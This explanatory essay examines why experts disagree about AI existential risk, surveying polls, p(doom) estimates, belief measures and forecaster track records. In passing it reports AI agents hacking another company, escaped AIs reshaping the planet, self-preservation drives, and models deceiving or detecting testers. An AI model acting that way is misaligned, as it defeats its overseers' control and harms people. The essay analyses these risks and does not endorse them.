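# Why Experts Disagree About AI Risk, and When One May Call an Opponent Biased

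## How far apart are the experts on AI risk?

Researchers who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some put the probability below one in a thousand, while others think such a catastrophe is the most likely outcome. A person's estimate is informally called their p(doom). It is a credence, meaning a degree of belief stated as a probability, and is not calculated from past cases. Here, "the concerned" are people who give a high estimate and "the sceptical" are people who give a low one; the labels do not imply that either group is right.

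Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost any intellectual task at least as well as a capable person, though almost every study uses a different threshold. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Superforecasters are generalists whom researchers pick for their record of accurate short-term predictions.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave CNN a version of this argument that does not assume malice, in a story carried by Scripps News. He said that if escaped AIs have any goal that more computers would help them reach, and no reason to keep the planet fit for people, they will by default change it in ways people cannot survive.

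### Four camps

Experts who expect loss of control think companies will soon build systems smarter than people, nobody yet knows how to give such systems safe goals, and competition keeps the companies from stopping. They are mostly worried about future systems rather than current products. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, rates the extinction risk from current chatbots as low. In International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he worries instead about a superintelligence that arises when AI systems improve themselves.

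Others expect gradual, manageable change. They think a new capability has to pass through laboratories, factories, supply chains and laws before it can do large-scale harm, and that each of these gives people time to notice problems and correct them. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, told CNN that anyone can find blueprints for chemical weapons on the internet, but that regulation and policing keep the weapons rare.

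A third group thinks that present methods will not reach AGI, and that forecasts of doom within a few years are therefore about machines nobody knows how to build. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, 52.4% of the researchers thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought current methods were sufficient.

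Others put present harms first, such as biased automated decisions, mistreatment of workers, and the concentration of power in a few companies. They regard these as social problems that technology amplifies, and they object that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people AI already hurts. The quarrel became public in March 2023, when an open letter asked laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for six months and a group of researchers attacked it for dwelling on speculative risks. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) describe both sides of that dispute but argue that the two-camp picture is a stereotype, because the camps overlap, they disagree internally, and many people fit neither.

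Dividing the experts into four camps is a simplification too. In the Cybernews poll, 66% of the 103 researchers said that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years, and 52.4% said that it requires a breakthrough first. At least 19 of them must hold both opinions, so researchers can believe that today's methods fall short and still expect AGI soon.

### What the surveys found

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has polled authors from the leading machine learning venues four times since 2016. The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents. One question asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the wording and reports that the 1,321 people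 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Newspaper reports of a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, recounted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, left out the possibility of disempowerment.

AI Impacts collected its next round of responses in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports them. On the same general question, the median was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across three versions of the question combined, 51% of researchers gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave them at least 25%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25%, so even the middle half of the answers spans a factor of 25.

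The apparent doubling of researchers' fear in a year may reflect only a small shift in opinion, because people answer such questions in round numbers and the median can jump from one to the next.

The mean rose by only about two points. In the 2023 data, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The median had already reached 10% under the wording that produced 51%.

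The sample has limits. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, and about one person in ten replied, which left 1,580 respondents after checks. The sample probably includes too few staff from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its names. The answers also predate the summer of 2026, when about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that critics underrate its method, partly because earlier write-ups described it too briefly.

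The Cybernews poll is newer and much smaller. Of its respondents, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be good, while 29.1% expected it to be bad.

A November 2026 survey, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower spread than in any group of human experts. This agreement doesn't independently confirm the human estimates, because the models are probably repeating published polls from their training data.

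The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters and scores their predictions as they come due. Its report *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the round of 19 May to 10 June 2026, when panelists estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. But in FRI's 2022 persuasion tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. A low estimate for extinction is evidently compatible with a high estimate for a serious accident, and much of the disagreement is about how severe the damage would be.

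Individual experts are also unsure of their own forecasts. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that roughly half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and roughly half from uncertainty within each expert. Two experts whose central estimates look far apart may therefore each consider the other's estimate possible.

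### The public estimates of September 2026

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it might kill everyone before the decade ends. Hubinger publicly agreed, and more estimates followed. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) collects several, along with the conditions attached to them. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a web page that accompanies Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, lists older ones, including two from Paul Christiano, who invented a widely used method of training models on human feedback.

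| Who | Outcome | Horizon or condition | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate, 2026 | AI kills all humans | within a decade | 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" | International Business Times Australia |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic, 2026 | human extinction | within the next decade | over 10% | *Will AI kill us all* |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly Google DeepMind and OpenAI | human extinction | none stated | about 50% | *Will AI kill us all* |
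| Marcus Williams, OpenAI, 2026 (as reported) | human extinction | three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% | *Will AI kill us all* |
| Nate Soares, 2026 | everyone on the planet dies | none stated | "the most likely outcome" | Scripps News |
| Paul Christiano, 2023 | most humans die | within 10 years of AI that makes human labour obsolete | 20% | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies |
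| Paul Christiano, 2023 | humanity irreversibly messes up its future | same | 46% | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies |

Christiano commented again in September 2026 but gave no number this time. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

The critics CNN interviewed attacked the reasoning behind such figures. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that a scientific claim has to be falsifiable, and pointed out that nuclear facilities are not connected to the public internet. Xing asked for a chain of physical evidence, because a virus needs the right sequence, temperature and order of assembly, and one misplaced part ruins it. Soares answered that the route hardly matters, since the AI he fears could start from almost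 nothing and develop its own weapons. Xing calls that kind of argument "handwaving". They disagree about whether a forecaster must explain how a disaster would happen or can argue from the AI's capability alone, so more detail about viruses would not settle the dispute.

None of these critics gave a probability, so a list of published p(doom) figures overrepresents people who are willing to give one. The table above is therefore not a representative sample of the field.

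### What one number leaves out

Experts have given 10% estimates for very different events. The median researcher in the AI Impacts survey gave a 10% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, with no end date. Hinton gave the same chance of every human dying within ten years. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports a 10% estimate from more than 270 experts consulted by the MIT AI Risk Initiative. Their estimate was for over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years if nobody adds further safeguards, so a financial disaster in which nobody died would count. Anyone who accepts Hinton's figure has to give the MIT event at least a 10% chance over the same ten years, and presumably a much higher one.

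Christiano's estimate more than doubles when the outcome widens from mass death to a future that humanity has irreversibly spoiled. His beliefs about AI are the same in both answers, so the difference comes from the definition alone.

Time horizons are easily misreported. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changes this to "this decade", which ends some six years sooner, although the article itself quotes him correctly. A constant risk of 10% per decade would compound to about 54% by 2100. Few people think the risk is constant, but the calculation shows why a ten-year estimate should not be ranked alongside one with no end date.

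Question wording affects forecasts of timing most, and every estimate of risk by a given date depends on timing. AI Impacts asks some researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", which *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In December 2024, they gave even odds of this happening by 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey. AI Impacts asked other researchers when machines could take over every occupation, and their answer was 2098. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so one would expect the two dates to be close, but they are 56 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) puts the corresponding gap in the 2023 round at more than 69 years. The AI Impacts team does not know why the gap is so large.

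Estimates also depend on who answers. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered an adapted version of the extinction question before the talks began. Their mean was 50.5%, three times that of the researchers surveyed in 2023. The organisers had added the word "unimpeded" and offered ranges instead of a blank space, more than two years had passed, and the audience had chosen to attend an event on AI risk. Nobody can say how much each of these contributed to the difference.

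On their page, Soares and Yudkowsky raise a different objection to p(doom), that a single figure mixes up what AI would do with what governments will do about it. Suppose two people both think catastrophe has a 50% chance if development continues at full speed and a 5% chance if countries agree to slow down. If one thinks such an agreement is 90% likely and the other thinks it is 10% likely, their p(doom)s are 9.5% and 45.5%, even though they agree entirely about the technology. Williams's 70% is easier to interpret than most public estimates because he attached the condition.

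### Belief and plausibility

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and prominent sceptic, calls the percentages gut feelings, and Hinton himself told CNN that anybody who estimates them is "just making a wild guess". *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes measures that would show how much of an estimate is guesswork.

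Lohn starts with a six-sided die of which you have seen three faces, one with a star and two blank. A reasonable estimate of the probability of rolling a star is 1/3, the share among the faces you have seen. But only one of the six faces certainly has a star, and up to four could have one. Lohn calls 1/6 the Belief in a star, which is the strength of the evidence for it, and 4/6 its Plausibility, which is what remains after you subtract the evidence against it from 1. The difference, 3/6, is ignorance about the three faces you haven't seen.

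Three numbers that add up to one then describe an expert's view of AI: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. Lohn converts these to an ordinary probability by dropping the ignorance and taking p = C / (C + N). For the die, this gives (1/6) / (3/6) = 1/3.

He applies this to a 2023 adversarial collaboration, a study that the two sides carried out together, in which the sceptical group put the risk at 0.001 and the concerned group at 0.25. The figures differ by a factor of 250. They are nevertheless compatible with these states of mind:

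| | C (Belief) | N | I | p = C / (C + N) | Plausibility (C + I) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.25 | 0.9985 |

Here both groups see exactly the same, very slight, evidence for catastrophe, but the sceptical group thinks there is a good deal of evidence against it, while the concerned group thinks there is almost none. Arguing about how AI might kill people would therefore not help them, and they would do better to discuss the reasons for thinking it will not.

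Lohn does not claim that the groups held these views, since nobody asked them the extra questions. He suspects from their stated reasons that their Beliefs differed too. The example also depends heavily on his conversion rule. A concerned expert in the table admits to 99.8% ignorance, and the rule calculates the 25% probability from the remaining 0.2% alone. Another common rule, which splits the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes, converts the same triplets to about 25% for the sceptical group and 50% for the concerned group. This shrinks the gap from 250-fold to twofold.

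Combining experts' estimates raises the same difficulty. Lohn imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they are ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief is 0.32. If they are instead certain of no catastrophe for the rest, it falls to 0.042 under one standard rule and 0.03 under another. He concedes that such varied results are an important shortcoming and that the new measures, like the old one, are attempts to quantify something unknowable. These problems don't affect his practical request, which needs no formula. He wants anyone who asks an expert for a probability to also ask how strong the evidence is for catastrophe and how strong it is against.

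### The size of the risk and what to do about it

Some of the disagreement is about facts. Bristow and colleagues trace much of the dispute between the present-harms and alignment camps to how likely each thinks it is that developers will build autonomous systems nobody can control. Disagreements about urgency, funding and even good faith follow from this, so much of the argument would end if the two camps agreed on that probability.

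But Bristow and colleagues also find a difference in values that would remain even if the two camps agreed on the probabilities. Alignment researchers tend to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future generations, while the present-harms camp gives priority to people who already bear the heaviest burdens. A researcher can also take extinction seriously without ranking it first. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk when asked an open question about their main concern. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% of respondents thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

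Specialists in AI risk differ just as widely over which risks concern them most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who each picked the three domains that most concerned them for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5%.

Researchers' p(doom) is a poor guide to their policy preferences. AI Impacts asked researchers which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. A faster pace was chosen by 34%, the current one by 29% and a slower one by 34%. About half of the sample gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance. If similar people answered both questions, then at least roughly one researcher in seven thinks the risk is that high but does not prefer a slower pace. Researchers agreed more about safety research, with 72% in favour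 of increasing it.

Opinion may have changed since then. In the October 2026 Cybernews poll, nearly four in ten researchers wanted slower development of the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on 7 November that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping it. This may well be the same poll, with the answers for slowing and stopping added together. The question differs from the one AI Impacts asked, so the figures do not show a trend.

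People who are similarly alarmed about AI also make different demands. Yudkowsky wants a complete halt to the training of superhuman systems. Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, wants limits on deploying models that could evade human control. Coxon has suggested agreements on the pace of development and a temporary ban on raising capabilities. Soares and Yudkowsky argue on their page that even a 5% chance of killing everyone would be far more than enough to justify shutting down the field at once. Hubinger's own estimate is more than twice that, yet he still works at Anthropic and believes the company is trying its best.

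## Who counts as an expert, and does being one make a risk estimate more reliable?

Evan Hubinger studies how AI systems could go wrong, Eric Xing builds them, and the superforecasters who put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.38% are skilled at forecasting but do neither for a living. Each could fairly be called an expert, but in a different subject. Surveys also define experts differently. AI Impacts surveys people who publish at the leading machine learning venues, while the expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also includes economists, policy researchers and industry leaders.

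### Building, failure and forecasting

People who build AI systems know what current methods can do and how much work an improvement takes. Safety researchers know how a system might pursue goals its makers did not intend, and how to test for this. Forecasters usually know less about AI than either group, but they have practice turning scattered evidence into probabilities and checking those probabilities against what happened.

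Builders and safety researchers also tend to reason differently. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, quotes machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between an "engineering" and a "philosophy" approach. Engineers start from problems that existing systems already have, or from small ones that will probably grow. Philosophers start from the limit of very advanced systems and accept thought experiments that would be implausible for today's. Experience with existing systems may not carry over to a machine that can detect when people are testing it. Arguments about very advanced systems may concern machines that nobody will ever build.

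The probability that AI kills everyone by 2100 depends on how quickly the technology improves, what goals the systems end up with, whether they could overcome human defences, and how governments respond. Nobody is an expert in all of these. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls the resulting problem "epistemic trespassing" in his 2019 paper of that name. A trespasser is competent in one field but passes judgement in another, where he lacks the evidence, the skills to weigh it, or both. One of Ballantyne's examples is Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and then promoted large doses of vitamin C as medicine. Trespassers often don't notice that they are trespassing, because judging badly outside their field feels the same as judging well within it. Ballantyne adds that some questions are hybrids that no single field can answer, and recommends lower confidence and more collaboration with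 people from the other fields.

People who are concerned about AI risk often accuse sceptics of speaking outside their expertise. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, remarks that a software developer is not necessarily a cybersecurity expert, and that a computer vision specialist is likewise no authority on AI safety. That seems right, but the same charge can be made against the concerned side. When Nate Soares argues that an AI could start from almost nothing and develop its own weapons, his claim is about biology and manufacturing as well as AI. A superforecaster who estimates the chance of extinction by 2100 is relying on other people's research in machine learning and safety. If the question spans several fields, anyone who answers it alone is going outside their expertise at some point, so the charge is a reason for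 all of them to be less confident and doesn't favour either side.

### Choosing between experts from outside

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked what a novice who knows too little to judge a subject directly should do when two experts contradict each other. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice can still use: the arguments each expert gives, how many other experts agree with each one, how qualified people rate each expert's competence (including through degrees and prizes), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

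Experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice, because many of their premises are "esoteric", Goldman's term for claims that only specialists can check. A novice can still see whether one expert answers the other expert's objections. Goldman counts this as indirect evidence of competence, though a practised debater can do this and still be wrong.

Counting the experts who hold a view can mislead, because their opinions may not be independent. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he tells them. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A follower would agree with the guru in either case, so the ratio is 1, and a thousand followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own word. Experts who studied the same texts and talk mostly to each other are less dependent than these followers, but a hundred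 of them still provide much less evidence than a hundred independent opinions.

Credentials do not settle this dispute either. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award for the same line of work, yet Hinton and Bengio are alarmed about AI and LeCun is not. Both sides also have interests at stake. That leaves track records, which Goldman considers especially useful because they let a novice check an expert without sharing the expertise. In his example, only an astronomer can work out that a solar eclipse will occur on a given day in the next century, but anyone can see whether it happens. People trust astronomers about future eclipses because astronomers have been right about so many past ones.

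Experts also learn from their track records. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who studied the errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who studied how firefighters make good decisions in seconds, set out to find where they disagreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that visible cues reliably go with certain outcomes, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighters and chess players usually meet both conditions, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters do not. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is reliable, since people feel equally sure of intuitions they acquired in irregular environments.

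Experts can't learn to predict human extinction from experience, because it can happen only once and would leave no survivors. AI experts do get feedback, but on other questions. Builders find out within days whether a training run has failed, and safety researchers find out whether a model deceived its testers. Even these lessons may become outdated, because the systems change every few months. By Kahneman and Klein's standard, then, we have no grounds to trust the part of a p(doom) that comes from gut feeling, whether the number is high or low.

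It is sometimes possible to estimate the chance of an unprecedented event. Engineers can do this for a kind of reactor accident that has never happened, because they know how often pumps and valves fail and can combine the rates. AI risk is harder to estimate because most of the corresponding rates are unknown. Experts can still reason carefully about the parts of the problem, and outsiders can ask which of those parts anyone has been able to check.

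### Field's survey of 111 researchers

Surveys had recorded what AI researchers expect, but few had covered whether they know the safety literature. To find out, Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, mainly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, along with about 100 doctoral students and some 20 LinkedIn contacts. About 10%, or 111 people, responded. Most of the safety researchers among them came from the Cambridge fellowship programme where Field carried out the project.

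Participants rated how well they knew four terms from safety research and four from ordinary machine learning. They then rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field took these from the most common objections in 42 interviews that another researcher, Vael Gates, had held with AI experts. The results before any reading were as follows:

| Statement | Agree, all | Mean, safety researchers | Mean, academics | Mean, industry |
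|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may be moral patients, with welfare that matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
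| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers differ widely from the others on whether the risk is overstated and whether people could switch off a misbehaving system, but hardly at all on whether advanced systems will try to preserve themselves. Many of the builders seem to expect the behaviour that worries safety researchers and to believe they can deal with it. The industry respondents rejected the claim that safety work wastes time even more strongly than the safety researchers did.

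The safety column is based on very few people. Field gives the shares as 66.3% academics, 16.3% industry, 9.3% safety researchers and 8.1% others. Those percentages fit 86 answers rather than 111, which would mean eight safety researchers. However, every mean in their column is a whole number of sevenths, so the column probably comes from seven people. The gap over whether the risk is overstated is large enough that chance alone is unlikely to explain it, but seven people, mostly from one fellowship, cannot represent safety researchers in general.

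Field identifies two worldviews from the correlations between answers. People who see "AI as a controllable tool" tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that the risks are overstated. They know fewer safety terms and want AGI sooner. People who see "AI as an uncontrollable agent" expect AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, think researchers should worry about catastrophe, and more often work in safety. Respondents who wanted AGI soon rated the statement about switching AI off 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never want AGI built.

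These are clusters of beliefs, and they do not show that researchers divide into two groups. The same correlations would appear if researchers were spread evenly along a line from one view to the other. Many respondents also hold beliefs from both clusters. Since 43% called catastrophic risks overstated and 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about them, at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

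### Are the sceptics simply uninformed?

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with its premises. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) are blunter in *AI Risk Skepticism*, where they attribute a lack of urgency to "a lack of education" and sort sceptical arguments "by the type of mistaken thinking involved". Sorting the arguments that way assumes that they are mistaken, which is the point in dispute.

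The main evidence for the claim is that respondents who better knew the term "instrumental convergence" tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of -0.23). Among people familiar with "scalable oversight", which means keeping control of systems that have become more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought one can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of everyone else. Field describes the link between unfamiliarity and low concern as strong, but a correlation of -0.23 is not strong, since it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

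The paper also understates what the respondents knew. According to its abstract, only 21% "had heard of" instrumental convergence. In the results section, 21% is the share who knew the term well or knew a fair amount about it. Another 16% knew a little, and the remaining 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. So at least 37% had heard of the term, and probably a good deal more. A respondent can also know the idea without knowing its name. Half the respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI, which is much of what instrumental convergence predicts, though most of them did not know the term.

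Even a stronger correlation would not show whether learning the arguments makes people worried or worried people learn the arguments. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary has little reason to read about coherent extrapolated volition (a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed), and even less to apply for a safety fellowship. A survey of safety researchers would then find a great deal of concern whether or not the danger was real. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than one would expect from how many of them agree (in Goldman's terms, its likelihood ratio is closer to 1). People who build AI also select themselves, since someone convinced that AI will kill everyone is less likely to take a job making it more powerful.

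Suppose that seven safety researchers among Field's 86 respondents rated their knowledge of instrumental convergence two points higher than everyone else did, on the five-point scale. By a rough calculation using the spread of answers that Field reports, that difference and the gap between the two groups in how overstated they think the risk is would alone produce a correlation of about -0.16. About two thirds of the published correlation could therefore come from seven people who had chosen safety as a career, which would leave little relation between knowledge of the concept and concern about the risk among everyone else. Field does not report the correlation without them, though it would be easy to check.

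The survey tested whether information changes minds. After the first round of ratings, each participant read one of four short passages, assigned at random: a piece on the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook; an older warning about technology by Bill Joy; a passage from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which forecasts AGI by 2027; or, as a control, a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Readers liked Russell's passage best. When participants rated the nine statements again, concern rose slightly, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

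This is weak evidence against the ignorance theory, which predicts that people will become more concerned once they know more. But the readings took less than five minutes, and only 87 participants continued past them, or about 22 for each passage. A sample that small could easily miss a modest change. Field instead takes the result as a sign that the two worldviews are robust to new material. That interpretation is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that unfamiliarity is the problem, because better teaching won't do much if people keep their views whatever they read.

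Some sceptics clearly know the arguments. One of Field's respondents, when asked what was wrong with the reading, objected to extrapolating trends as though they could never flatten, and compared this with expecting transistors to shrink below the smallest physical length. The superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament heard the case for concern at length and mostly remained unpersuaded. On the other side, the safety researchers in Field's survey knew less about the harder machine learning concepts than their colleagues did, but nobody concludes from this that their concern is mere ignorance.

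Ignorance probably explains some scepticism, since a third of the respondents had at most heard of the alignment problem, and people rarely worry about something they have never considered. But selection explains the same correlation at least as well, since people who are already concerned may be more likely to study AI safety, and a single survey cannot separate the two explanations. A better test would randomly assign researchers to a full course on AI safety or on another subject, and ask both groups for their estimates before and after. The safety course should leave researchers more concerned than the other group if ignorance is the cause, but should change little if concern mainly determines who would have signed up for it voluntarily.

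### What the track records show

The best comparison of experts and forecasters comes from that 2022 tournament, in which 169 domain specialists and superforecasters predicted events up to 2100. By September 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the scores. For AI, it compares the groups on four benchmark questions. Three asked how well the best language models would do on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth asked when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

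| Outcome that occurred | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by much more. On each of the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The same rapid improvement in language models decided all four outcomes, so the questions are far from independent. Multiplying the ratios as if they were independent would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. It is safer to treat the four results as little more than one observation, which favours the experts by perhaps two or three to one.

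Over all 38 questions, the experts' advantage disappeared. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to rule out chance. Results on green technology suggest why. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The AI specialists may have understood their field better, or they may just have been optimistic about it, as experts often are about their own field, at a time when AI happened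 to advance quickly.

Individual forecasters of both kinds easily beat a sample of the educated public, but they did not beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

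The Institute also found no statistically significant correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their long-run estimates of existential risk. All the correlations were close to zero. The tournament does not support the common sceptical argument that one should believe superforecasters, who give the lowest estimates, because they have the best records. Nor does it support the reply that one should believe AI experts' higher estimates because they did better on AI. Still, a score based on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill, and noise makes any real correlation harder to find.

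An earlier test gave results similar to those from the AI questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* summarises forecasts of benchmark scores that Steinhardt collected between 2021 and 2023. Superforecasters on the Hypermind platform underestimated progress the most, while the forecasting site Metaculus and Steinhardt himself did best. Machine learning researchers had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters still underestimated progress.

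Newer forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel show that experts can also underestimate AI progress. In late 2025, the panel's median expert expected the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. According to a comment under the post, however, the test set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

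In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the best 80% time horizon that any AI would reach by the end of the year. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the AI can complete 80% of the time. The starting figure was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the research organisation METR added an Anthropic model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, so most of the growth expected by December had already happened. These are early outcomes on two questions, and a full scoring would need many more.

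The superforecasters also seem to have learned from their mistakes. In the same round, they expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2028, while the experts expected it by 2030. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, they raised their rating of AI's likely social impact by 2040, on the forecaster Nate Silver's ten-point scale, about twice as much as the experts did. The idea that superforecasters always underestimate AI may be out of date.

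Some of the most concerned forecasters have made the opposite error, expecting faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes AI automating programming and then reaching superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026 the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reported that measured progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace the jump to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, and the group expects slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further. The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Averages over categories of prediction range from 58% to 66%, while individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group graded its own predictions, but it based its headline figure on the less favorable method.

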